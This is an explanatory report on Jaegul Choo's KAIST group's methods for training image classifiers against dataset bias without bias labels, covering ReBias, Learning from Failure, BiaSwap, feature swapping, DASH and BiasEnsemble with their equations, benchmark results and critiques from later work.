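# Jaegul Choo's work on training image classifiers against bias without bias labels

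## The problem, and the assumption that bias is learned first

An image classifier trained on labelled examples will use anything in the pictures that helps predict the label. If nearly every waterbird in the training set floats on water, the classifier can score well by recognising water, but it will then misjudge a duck standing in a field. Researchers call this dataset bias, or reliance on a shortcut or spurious correlation. One remedy is to give every training image a bias label, which records the misleading feature it has, and to correct for that feature during training. But this requires knowing what the feature is and paying people to annotate it.

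Jaegul Choo is a machine-learning researcher at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university. His group has published a series of methods for training image classifiers against bias without bias labels. His students and colleagues lead most of the papers, and Choo is usually the senior author.

The standard toy case is Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST images of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the digit. For example, almost all zeros might be red and almost all ones green. This report uses the terms of Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, a paper from Choo's group. The digit's shape is the intrinsic attribute, because it defines the class, and its colour is the bias attribute, because it only accompanies the class. A red zero is then a bias-aligned example and a green zero a bias-conflicting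 one. The conflicting share is the percentage of training images that are bias-conflicting, so a lower share means a more severe bias. At a share of 0.5%, their training set has 54,751 aligned images and 249 conflicting ones. A single network trained on the average loss with no correction, which is what ordinary training means here, then classifies only 35.2% of images correctly on an unbiased test set, where colour no longer predicts the digit. At a share of 5%, it classifies 82.2% correctly.

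Four other datasets recur:

- Corrupted CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small object photographs, each with its own usual kind of image damage, such as frost or blur.
- BFFHQ consists of portraits, with age (young or old) as the target and gender as the bias. Young women and old men fill all but 96 of the 19,200 training images, a conflicting share of 0.5%.
- BAR, short for Biased Action Recognition, shows six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tests on the same actions elsewhere.
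- Waterbirds shows waterbirds and landbirds, mostly on matching water and land backgrounds.

With only two classes, half of an unbiased test set is still aligned, so a classifier that uses only the bias gets that half right. Authors therefore often report conflicting accuracy, measured only on the conflicting test images, or worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of class and bias attribute.

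### ReBias

This line of work starts with ReBias, which a team of five, with Choo as fourth author, presented at the ICML conference in 2020. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) noted that nobody can list all the textures in the world, but it is easy to build a network that relies on little besides texture. In their ImageNet experiment, this deliberately limited network processes patches 43 pixels wide, compared with 435 for the main network. A patch that small can show ripples on water but not the outline of a swan.

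They train the patch network on the same task, so that it leans on colour and texture, and penalise the main network whenever its features depend statistically on those of the patch network. The penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It compares which pairs of images the two networks treat as similar, and with the kernels that Bahng and colleagues chose it equals zero exactly when the two outputs are independent. Writing f for the main network, g for the patch network and L for the classification loss, the objective is

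$$\min_f \left\{ L(f) + \lambda \max_g \left[ \mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g L(g) \right] \right\}.$$

The two networks take turns. The patch network moves as close to the main network as it can while still doing the task, and then the main network moves away again. If the patch network treats two images as alike, the penalty pushes the main network to tell them apart.

On Biased MNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 33.4% to 64.2% when 0.3% of the training images conflicted with the bias. At 1%, accuracy fell slightly, from 89.1% to 88.1%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, where clusters of similar textures served as bias labels at test time, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5%.

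ReBias needs no bias labels, but someone must name the type of bias in advance, because choosing a patch network amounts to declaring that the bias is colour or texture. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, another paper from Choo's group, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) therefore class ReBias with the methods that predefine the bias.

### Learning from Failure

A different KAIST group removed that requirement, and the later methods from Choo's group build on its work. *Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) also trains one network to be biased and a second to differ from it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes both methods as "be different" supervision. But in LfF, the biased network gets its bias from the order in which networks learn attributes. If the bias attribute is the easier one to learn, a network whose training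 keeps reinforcing its early correct predictions will end up relying on it.

The loss that produces this behaviour is generalized cross-entropy (GCE). Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct label of an image. Ordinary cross-entropy (CE) is −log p. GCE is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

with q between 0 and 1, and it turns into ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0. Differentiating both losses by p gives −p^(q−1) for GCE and −1/p for cross-entropy, so the GCE gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. An aligned image with p = 0.95 then has a gradient weight of about 0.96, and a conflicting image with p = 0.02 has one of about 0.06.

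The weight matters because ordinary cross-entropy produces the largest gradients for the images a network gets wrong. The gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.05 for the aligned image here and 0.98 for the conflicting one, a ratio of about twenty. The GCE weight reduces that ratio to about 1.3, so when aligned images outnumber conflicting ones by 99 to 1, the conflicting ones have little effect on training.

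The debiased model trains at the same time on the same images with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has a weight:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{CE(biased)}}{\mathrm{CE(biased)} + \mathrm{CE(debiased)}}.$$

Suppose the aligned image has p = 0.95 under the biased model and 0.6 under the debiased one. The losses are 0.051 and 0.511, so w is about 0.09. If a conflicting image has p = 0.02 under the biased model and 0.3 under the debiased one, the losses are 3.91 and 1.20, and w is about 0.76.

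That difference per image is large but still not enough, because at a conflicting share of 1%, the 99 aligned images would together carry about twelve times the weight of the single conflicting one. The biased model has to become far more certain. At p = 0.999 on the aligned images, their w drops to 0.002, and the conflicting image outweighs all of them combined. An experiment by Nam and colleagues fits this arithmetic. When they trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy, LfF reached 49.9% on Colored MNIST at a 1% share, no better than ordinary training at 50.3%. With GCE it reached 74.0%. A biased model trained with ordinary cross-entropy also partly learns the digits, so its failures no longer indicate which images conflict.

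At a conflicting share of 0.5%, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on Colored MNIST and from 17.9% to 31.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Whether LfF beats ReBias depends on the bias. Lee and colleagues compared the two at the same share in their 2021 paper. On Colored MNIST, where a patch network suits the bias perfectly, ReBias reached 70.5% and LfF 52.5%. On BFFHQ, LfF did better, with a conflicting accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 59.5% for ReBias and 56.9% for ordinary training.

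### When the easy feature comes first

LfF depends on the bias being easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the two. On the same kind of biased data, with 1% of examples conflicting with the bias, they trained the network to predict colour instead of digit, or the type of corruption instead of the object.

| Dataset | Target | Bias | Unbiased accuracy after biased training data | After unbiased training data |
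|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions but harmful in only one, and the training curves also differ between the two cases. When the bias is harmful, the loss on aligned images quickly falls to near zero, while the loss on conflicting images rises before it falls. When the bias is harmless, the two curves are nearly the same.

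This is good evidence that correlation alone does not explain the damage. It is weaker evidence that ease explains it, because Nam and colleagues infer which attribute is easier from the outcome that ease is supposed to explain. They also tried to vary ease by degrees. On Colored MNIST, accuracy under ordinary training stayed between 49.7% and 51.0% across four levels of colour noise. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 35.4% to 22.7% as the corruption grew more severe, but severe corruption also makes the object harder to see.

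In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built both the bias and the intrinsic feature from strings of bits, so they could directly control how easy each was to learn. Some features were parities, the product of several bits coded as +1 or −1. A parity gives a network almost no signal until the network has found all of its bits. Others were "staircases", which a network can learn one step at a time and which, they argue, better resemble learning on real data. When the bias was a parity of 4 bits and the intrinsic feature a parity of 10, the network learned the bias in an early spike, much as LfF requires. With staircases of 7 and 14 steps, it learned both features together.

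They then ran JTT and Spare, two methods that, like LfF, use an early model's errors to find conflicting examples. They scored the result by the Jaccard index, which is the number of images both flagged and actually conflicting, divided by the number that are either. On the staircase data and on a harder set of composite images, the best score stayed below 0.5, and training harder on the flagged examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. LfF was not in that test, but Qiu and colleagues list it, along with BiaSwap from Choo's group, among the methods that make the same assumption. They add that the usual benchmarks tend to use biases much simpler than the target. If so, success on Colored MNIST is little evidence that a method can handle a bias roughly as complicated as the target.

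Their analysis also helps explain why networks learn conflicting images late when the assumption holds. Once part of a network has learned the bias as well as it can, the gradient towards the intrinsic feature is multiplied by 4a(1 − a), where a is the share of images that match the bias. At a = 0.99, this is about 0.04. Learning becomes much slower but does not stop. With unlimited fresh data, their networks eventually learned the intrinsic feature even at that level.

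LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) note in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that popular debiasing methods rest on conditions without theoretical justification, and they provide some for a small case. The label in their model depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts it, while a third bit agrees with the label most of the time. They prove that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. In their main theorem, accuracy goes to 1 on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where it conflicts, but only if the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule.

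Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition that lends itself to arithmetic. In an idealised network with two classes, the bias comes first if

$$\beta_s(2a-1) > \beta_c,$$

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the bias and of the intrinsic feature. BFFHQ has an aligned share of 99.5%, so the bracket is 0.99 and the bias need only be about 1% stronger than the intrinsic feature. If a quarter of the images conflicted, it would have to be twice as strong. The very low conflicting shares in these benchmarks are therefore favourable ground for the assumption. On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi also fed a network the background and the bird separately during training, and its response to the background settled much sooner.

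They deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so nobody can check the condition before training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, offer a measurable candidate for one narrow setting, a linear classifier on top of a finished network. There the simple features are the directions in which the network's representation varies most, and the classifier favours them because it can use them with small coefficients. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removes this preference without any bias labels. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks instead prefer frequent patterns, and that simple patterns just happen to be frequent. Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in Colored MNIST, because the same red recurs in thousands of zeros while the handwritten shape varies from person to person.

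The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added to each MNIST image one pixel whose position reveals the digit. SGD learned the stronger feature first, which was the digit when the pixel was faint and the pixel when it was brighter. Muon, a newer optimiser, learned both at once, so a biased model trained with it would presumably learn some of the intrinsic attribute from the start. Nam and colleagues used a third optimiser, Adam, which the proofs above do not strictly cover. The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a network switches from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only once there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity.

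### Other reasons for learning an image late

Even when the bias is learned first, the biased model may get an image wrong because the image is mislabelled, not because it conflicts with the bias. GCE comes from research on mislabelled data, where it was meant to stop networks from fitting suspicious images. LfF instead uses it to find such images and then gives them more weight when training the debiased model. Nam and colleagues note the parallel with earlier findings that networks learn randomly labelled examples late.

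Even a small rate of label errors can cause trouble. If 1% of the age labels in BFFHQ were wrong, there would be 192 mislabelled images, twice the number of conflicting ones. The LfF weight partly protects against this, because an image on which both models have equally high loss gets a w of 0.5 rather than one near 1. That is still more than five times the weight of the aligned image in the example above, and it rises towards 1 if the debiased model memorises the wrong label. Correctly labelled images can cause the same problem, since later work found that unusual aligned images are also learned late.

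Fazla and Hashemi agree that a single loss score mixes up bias with real difficulty, so they compute two. They first train a biased model, freeze it, and then train a second model on what the first leaves unexplained. An image's score in each stage is the sum of its losses during that stage. A conflicting image with a clear bird in it should score high in the first stage and low in the second, whereas a mislabelled one should score high in both. A network trained in the ordinary way on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen with these scores, had a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than the standard model. This answers the worry about difficult images, but the first stage still depends on the bias being learned first.

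### Two features, one dataset

A deeper objection is that images and labels alone may not be enough to identify which feature is the bias. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. The first agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. In one scenario, the first feature determines the label, with some noise, and the second is only correlated with it, agreeing 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In another scenario, the second feature determines the label, and the first feature's agreement varies between 80% and 70%. When the halves are pooled, both scenarios produce identical data, so whatever an algorithm learns from that data will be wrong in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that a competing explanation of this kind exists for a broad class of data.

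They also tested LfF on two datasets, one where digit shape is the true feature and one where colour is. LfF scored 21.2% on the first and 74.2% on the second, compared with 14.5% and 80.1% for ordinary training. The low first figure is a little unfair to LfF, because a quarter of the labels in that dataset disagree with the digit's shape, so many of the hard images are just noisy. This is the same problem as in the previous objection. In the Colored MNIST dataset from Choo's group, the shape always matches the label.

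BFFHQ shows how close the two objections are. Its 96 conflicting images are of young men and old women, labelled by age. Someone who took the two classes to be "female" and "male" would think those 96 images were mislabelled. Nothing in the 19,200 images and their labels rules out that reading.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a method needs either extra information, such as the time or place of each photograph, or an explicit assumption, and they count LfF's reliance on early learning as such an assumption. Nam and colleagues do not dispute the need for outside knowledge, but they reply that their method needs only a yes or no answer to whether the bias in a dataset is of the kind that networks learn first. The answer is easy for BFFHQ because the people who built the dataset chose gender as the bias. But Nam and colleagues also recommend their approach for biases that nobody has identified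 yet, and it is hard to see who could answer the question then.

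## Creating the missing examples: BiaSwap and feature swapping

Even if the bias is learned first and LfF gives high weights to exactly the right images, BFFHQ has only 96 of them. A network that trains mostly on 96 photographs can memorise them without learning what makes a face look young or old. In 2021, Choo's group published two methods that address this shortage by building new conflicting examples out of the aligned images, which are plentiful and show each class in many forms.

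The case for creating the missing examples rests on an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who separately varied how many distinct conflicting images a network sees and how often it sees them. They drew the conflicting images either from a dataset in which 5% of images were conflicting or from one in which 1% were. For Colored MNIST, that gave pools of 2,449 and 491 conflicting images. Each training batch of 256 images contained either 128 conflicting images or two.

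| Pool | Conflicting images per batch | Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy | Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 128 | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| Large | 2 | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| Small | 128 | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| Small | 2 | 49.91% | 23.98% |

On Colored MNIST, the network scored almost 11 points higher with two conflicting images per batch from the large pool than with 128 per batch from the small one. It did so even though each conflicting image appeared only about once in every 313,000 training images with the large pool, compared with about once in every 980 with the small pool.

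Frequency also mattered, since 128 per batch beat two per batch with either pool. Lee and colleagues describe the result as evidence for diversity, but they varied the number of images and did not compare equally large pools of similar and dissimilar digits. The extra images were also real, so the experiment did not show whether manufactured examples would help as much.

### BiaSwap

Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, manufacture whole pictures. They first train a biased model with the GCE loss, as in LfF, and then use it to divide the training set into aligned and conflicting images. Each image x gets the score

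$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \left| c(x) - p_{\max}(x) \right|,$$

where c(x) is 1 if the biased model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it does not, and p_max(x) is the probability it gives to its preferred class. Take three invented digits:

- The model recognises a red zero with a confidence of 0.99, so the score is 0.01.
- It takes a green zero for a one with a confidence of 0.95, so the score is 0.95.
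- It classifies another green zero correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.60, so the score is 0.40.

Every image that scores above the mean of the whole training set counts as conflicting. If 99% of the images scored 0.01 and the rest 0.95, the mean would be about 0.02, and both green zeros would be above it.

The thresholds were very low, at 0.0358 on Colored MNIST and 0.008 on BFFHQ. On BFFHQ, even an image that the biased model classifies correctly with 99% confidence counts as conflicting. Because the threshold is a mean, some images always score above it, whether or not the dataset contains any conflicting ones. The training images of BAR are all supposed to be aligned, but the rule still flagged some of them. Flagging climbers with a lot of sky behind them is reasonable, because the usual background is brown rock. Flagging divers in unusual poses is not, because a pose has little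 to do with being underwater. For the divers, the score measures difficulty more than bias. Fazla and Hashemi tried to separate the two by using two scores.

Kim and colleagues evaluate the split by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that conflict) and recall (the share of conflicting images that the split flags). They report scores of 94.74 on Colored MNIST and 67.70 on BFFHQ when 1% of the images conflict. But each score averages the F1 for conflicting images with the F1 for aligned ones. Aligned images are easy to find when they make up 99% of the data, so a split that flagged nothing would still score about 50.

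The reported precision and recall for BFFHQ, 65.52% and 70.62%, are averages of the same kind. If 1% of the images are conflicting, these averages imply that the split caught about 42% of the conflicting images and that only about 32% of the images it flagged really conflicted. In a training set of 19,200, the flagged group would contain about 80 conflicting images and 175 aligned ones. (Kim and colleagues write that they used the unbiased test set, but on evenly divided data the average precision cannot be lower than the average recall, as it is here. A 1% share also reproduces their F1 score.) For Colored MNIST, the same calculation gives a much higher recall of 84% and a precision of 95%.

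The next step is to find the part of each picture that carries the bias. Kim and colleagues use a class activation map for this. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a set of feature maps f_k, which record how strongly various patterns appear at each position (x, y). The classifier averages each map over the whole image and adds up the averages, with weights w_k^c, to get its score for class c. Applying the same weights before averaging gives

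$$I_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),$$

a heat map of the positions that raised the score for that class. Because this classifier is biased, the hottest positions should be where the bias attribute is.

A swapping autoencoder, an existing type of image-translation network, then makes the new images. It encodes an image as a content code and a style code, and can combine the content of one image with the style of another. BiaSwap takes the content from an aligned image and the style from a conflicting one. During training, a second network compares small patches of the result with patches of the conflicting image, and the autoencoder learns to make them match. The original autoencoder picks these patches at random, but BiaSwap picks them mostly from the hot regions of the map, so that the result has to match the conflicting image in the bias attribute.

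In one BFFHQ example, a smiling young woman in sunglasses becomes a young man, still smiling and wearing the sunglasses. The new picture is added to the training set as another "young" face, and a new classifier trains on the enlarged set in the ordinary way. This works only if the style comes from a conflicting image. If the split wrongly flags a young woman as conflicting, the swap produces another young woman.

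When Kim and colleagues removed the split, accuracy on the unbiased Colored MNIST test set fell from 86.0% to 43.0%, and accuracy on BFFHQ's bias-conflicting images fell from 58.9% to 45.0%, which is worse than ordinary training. Choosing the patches at random lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points on Colored MNIST but by 7.7 on BFFHQ, where the images contain much more that the swap should not change.

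### What LfF loses on aligned images

Kim and colleagues also report accuracy on aligned test images, which earlier work tended to overlook. In their version of BFFHQ, 1% of images are bias-conflicting, so their figures are not comparable with those from the version with 0.5%.

| Method | BFFHQ, aligned | BFFHQ, conflicting | BAR, aligned | BAR, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.60% | 51.03% | 95.00% | 49.59% |
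| LfF | 59.85% | 55.61% | 91.67% | 52.13% |
| BiaSwap | 99.13% | 58.87% | 93.33% | 52.4% |

On BFFHQ, LfF gained less than 5 points on the conflicting images and lost almost 39 on the aligned ones. Its accuracy on both kinds was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had unlearned most of the shortcut without learning much about age. A network that had learned to judge age would do well on both kinds, while one that had reversed the shortcut, taking women for old and men for young, would do well on the conflicting images and fail on the aligned ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that LfF emphasises the few conflicting images so heavily that the network underfits all the others.

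Accuracy on conflicting images alone doesn't show this, because LfF scored higher than ordinary training on those images. Averaged over both kinds of image, LfF scored 57.7%, ordinary training 74.8% and BiaSwap 79.0%.

The size of the loss probably depends on when training stops. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained LfF on a version of BFFHQ with no conflicting images. Its aligned accuracy was 97.9% at the point in training that did best on held-out images resembling the training set, but 67.9% at the point with the highest conflicting accuracy. A researcher who picks the stopping point by conflicting accuracy may therefore choose a model that has become much worse on aligned images. On BAR, however, the loss was only about 3 points.

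BiaSwap avoids the trade-off because it adds images without reducing the weight of any. On conflicting photographs, it beat LfF by only 3.3 points on BFFHQ and 0.3 on BAR, and Kim and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. Its lead was large on Colored MNIST. When 0.5% of the training images were conflicting, BiaSwap reached 85.8% accuracy on the unbiased test set, compared with 61.6% for LfF and 32.7% for ordinary training.

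### Feature swapping

Lee and colleagues recombine features inside the classifier, so they don't need to generate realistic images. Later papers call their method DisEnt or DFA.

Two encoders process every image. The intrinsic encoder E_i turns it into a list of numbers z_i, and the bias encoder E_b turns it into another list z_b. The two lists are joined end to end as z = [z_i; z_b], and two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, each predict the class from the whole of z. C_b trains with the GCE loss, which steers it towards the easy attribute. C_i trains with ordinary cross-entropy and the LfF weight W, which is high when C_b has a larger loss on the image than C_i:

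$$L_{\mathrm{dis}} = W(z)\,\mathrm{CE}(C_i(z), y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\mathrm{GCE}(C_b(z), y).$$

Both classifiers receive all the features, but the error of C_i updates only the intrinsic encoder, and the error of C_b updates only the bias encoder. Without this gradient blocking, C_i would also push information about the digit's shape into the bias encoder.

After 10,000 iterations, the swapping begins. The method shuffles the bias features among the images in a batch, so that each z_i is joined to the bias features of some other image. If z_i comes from a red zero and the bias features come from a green one, the result stands for a green zero, even if there is no such image in the dataset. C_i must now answer "zero", which is the label y of the first image, and C_b must answer "one", the label ỹ of the second:

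$$L_{\mathrm{swap}} = W(z)\,\mathrm{CE}(C_i(z_{\mathrm{swap}}), y) + \lambda_b\,\mathrm{GCE}(C_b(z_{\mathrm{swap}}), \tilde{y}).$$

Training minimises L_dis plus a multiple of L_swap. At test time, only the answer of C_i counts.

Two details limit the shuffle's contribution. With ten digits, about nine in ten random partners belong to a different class and so bring the wrong colour. With two classes, as in BFFHQ, about half the partners belong to the same class, and swapping features between two young women creates no new combination. The swap loss also uses the weight W of the image that supplied the intrinsic features, so aligned images, which were supposed to contribute their variety, keep their low weights after the swap. There are so many of them that their combined effect may still be considerable.

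| Dataset (0.5% conflicting) | Ordinary training | LfF | Feature swapping | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy | 35.19% | 52.50% | 65.22% | 70.47% |
| BFFHQ, conflicting accuracy | 56.87% | 62.2% | 63.87% | 59.46% |

Feature swapping is clearly better than LfF on Colored MNIST but worse than ReBias. On BFFHQ, it leads LfF by only 1.7 points over three runs, and LfF's results have a standard deviation of 1.0. Lee and colleagues did not compare feature swapping with BiaSwap.

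Lee and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. On Colored MNIST with a conflicting share of 1%, ordinary training reached 52.09%, and the two encoders without swapping reached 74.03%. Swapping from the start lowered this slightly to 72.29%, while swapping after 10,000 iterations raised it to 81.73%. They explain that the two kinds of feature are still mixed together early in training, so shuffling them only adds noise. About three quarters of the total improvement came from the encoders and the weights, and the rest came from the new examples. On BFFHQ, ordinary training reached 56.87%, the encoders without swapping 59.4%, swapping from the start 61.27%, and later swapping 63.87%. Even early swapping helped there, and without swapping the method scored lower than LfF.

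Lee and colleagues also tested whether the trained network really separates the features. They gave each test image the bias features of another and checked whether the classifiers were still correct. On Colored MNIST, accuracy for the digit fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, and C_b still identified the colour correctly 94.3% of the time. On BFFHQ, swapping also made little difference, but C_b's accuracy for gender was no better than chance, at 49.0% before the swap and 51.6% after it. The bias encoder had not learned a usable representation of gender from the faces, so the BFFHQ result is weak evidence that swapping works for the reason given.

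Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, because conflicting images are scarce and because attributes such as age and gender are complex and closely correlated. They add that some biases may need specially designed components, which would again require naming the type of bias in advance. Kim and colleagues expect BiaSwap to have trouble with complex combinations of biases and with small training sets.

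### Newer image generators

Image generators have improved greatly since 2021, but they can have the same biases as the classifiers. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, found that Stable Diffusion often draws water even when the prompt is for a waterbird on land. They got better training images by fine-tuning the model separately on each combination of class and bias attribute, which requires bias labels.

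In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) make use of this weakness. They train a generator on the biased dataset, use it to produce 1,000 mostly aligned images per class, and train the biased model on those alone, so it cannot memorise the real conflicting images. LfF with this biased model reached 70.9% accuracy on BFFHQ's conflicting images, compared with 63.0% for standard LfF. Some of that gain may come from the new model's different architecture and its pretraining on ImageNet.

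Seo and colleagues consider the hardest case, a training set without any conflicting images. Feature swapping then has no examples from which to learn that colour and digit are separate, and in their test it classified fewer than 1% of the conflicting Colored MNIST images correctly. Their method, BiasEdit, gets the missing information from outside the dataset. A vision-language model lists keywords for every image, and a statistical test picks the keyword most informative about each class. For BFFHQ, these are "woman" for the young and "man" for the old. An image editor then follows instructions to make changes such as turning a young woman into a young man. Accuracy on conflicting BFFHQ images rose from 38.0% to 62.5%, while accuracy on aligned images stayed at about 99%.

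Editing existing photographs worked better than generating new ones. When Seo and colleagues generated new faces from text descriptions, average accuracy on BFFHQ fell to 62.0%, below the 68.6% of ordinary training. BiasEdit also has to discard the keyword for the class itself, so someone must have named the classes "young" and "old". Those names identify which attribute is the class, which Lin and colleagues showed may not be clear from the images and labels alone.

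### DASH

A person can also supply this knowledge directly. *DASH* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2022), with Choo as last author, presents a visual tool for doing so. The tool shows all the images as points on a map, with similar images close together and the misclassified ones marked. In a fruit dataset, the user might notice that the errors include green bananas and green oranges, and guess that the classifier relies on colour. Heat maps show which parts of each image influenced the prediction. The user then chooses a source image and a group of images with the desired style, and a translation network called XploreGAN combines them. If the results look right, the user adds them to the training set, retrains the classifier and checks which images it now misclassifies.

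Ten people with experience in computer vision tried DASH on 450 photographs of fruit, where the bias was colour, and 680 cartoon faces, where it was sunglasses. The classifiers started below 55% accuracy. All ten participants reached 90% on the cartoons, and seven reached 65% on the fruit, after retraining two or three times on average. Kwon and colleagues had no comparison group working without the tool, and the participants knew there was a bias to find. The errors that revealed the bias were in a validation set that contained fruit in unusual colours. The validation images in BFFHQ are all aligned with the bias, so a user would have no such errors to notice.

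## Finding the conflicting examples more reliably

LfF gives conflicting images more weight and BiaSwap builds new ones from them, but both rely on a biased model to find them. If the biased model also learns the intrinsic attribute, it classifies some conflicting images correctly, and the method misses them. Choo's group tried to improve this step in two later papers. BiasEnsemble, from 2022, cleans the biased model's training data. A 2024 method uses BiasEnsemble to collect a purer set of conflicting images, then uses them to show the debiased model which parts of a picture matter.

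### A biased model that is not biased enough

In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues compared LfF's biased model with one they trained directly on true bias labels (colour or gender), using Colored MNIST and BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images. LfF's biased model was more accurate on the unbiased test set, which is a fault because it should learn only the bias. It also produced a smaller gap between the weights of conflicting and aligned images, and the resulting debiased model was less accurate.

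The fault is large on BFFHQ. A classifier that used only gender would get every conflicting face wrong, but LfF's biased model got 55.8% of them right at the end of training. Ordinary training reached 61.0% at its best point, so the GCE loss had made the model only a little more biased than a standard classifier. In the earlier example of LfF's weights, a conflicting image with p = 0.02 under the biased model had a weight of 0.76. If the biased model learns enough about age to give that image p = 0.5, the weight drops to 0.37.

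Lee and colleagues explain that conflicting images act like mislabelled ones for a model meant to learn the bias. To test this, they removed some of the images from the biased model's training data but still trained the debiased model on all of them. Besides BFFHQ, they used Dogs & Cats, a set of about 8,100 animal photographs in which fur colour is the bias.

| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Resulting conflicting share | BFFHQ, conflicting accuracy | Dogs & Cats, conflicting accuracy |
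|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.6% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.33% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.0% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Removing about 154 of the 192 conflicting faces raised the debiased model's accuracy by 17 points. (The first row is lower than LfF's usual score because the biased models here trained with ordinary cross-entropy.) Removing 80% of the aligned faces as well cut accuracy to 69.12%, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the biased model also needs plenty of aligned images. A simpler explanation fits the BFFHQ results about as well, namely that accuracy depends mostly on the share of conflicting images in the biased model's data. Removing the aligned faces brings that share back to 1%. On Dogs & Cats, the number of aligned images clearly matters too, because a conflicting share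 of 0.33% with fewer aligned images gave a worse result than a share of 0.6% with all of them.

### BiasEnsemble

Lee and colleagues used bias labels to choose which images to remove in that test. BiasEnsemble has to guess. It trains five networks with the GCE loss from different random starts, each for only 1,000 iterations, compared with 50,000 for the main training. A network votes to keep an image if it gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.99, and the image stays if at least three of the five vote for it:

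$$\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\left[p_m(y \mid x) \ge 0.99\right] \ge 3.$$

The final biased model trains only on the remaining images. It still calculates a loss for the discarded ones, because LfF uses that loss to set their weights.

The method uses five networks because a bias such as gender consists of many visual features, and a network that has trained for 1,000 iterations relies on only some of them. Lee and colleagues compared heat maps from five such networks with outlines of the parts of each face. The hot region of one network's map covered 98% of the lips but only 4% of the hair. Another's covered 74% of the eyebrows, 37% of the hair and 18% of the lips. A network that relies on lips may have low confidence in classifying a woman whose lips are hard to see, while others recognise her as a woman by her hair or eyebrows.

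This complicates the assumption that bias is learned first. Each network quickly learned some of what goes with gender, but none learned all of it, so an aligned image can still look like an exception to what one of them learned. The counts from BFFHQ fit this. Going from one network to five raised the proportion of aligned images kept from 84.5% to 92.2%, while the proportion of conflicting images wrongly kept stayed at 24%. On BAR, five networks wrongly kept 51% of the conflicting images, but that is only about seven of 14 photographs.

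A stricter vote shows why it matters which aligned images stay. Requiring all five votes leaves only about four conflicting faces in BFFHQ, but it also leaves only 57.5% of the aligned ones, and LfF reaches just 70.00%. Conflicting faces make up about 0.04% of that data, a smaller share than in any row of the table above, so the share cannot be the whole explanation. The strict vote probably removes unusual aligned faces, on which at least one network had low confidence. The biased model then never trains on such faces, so its losses on them are high and LfF gives them high weights.

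With the majority vote, the results at a conflicting share of 1% were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble | Feature swapping | Feature swapping with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.14% | 76.81% | 81.17% | 79.99% | 82.11% |
| BFFHQ | 60.96% | 69.24% | 75.08% | 66.00% | 73.48% |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.06% | 71.72% | 81.52% | 65.74% | 80.74% |
| BAR | 70.55% | 70.16% | 73.36% | 70.33% | 73.29% |

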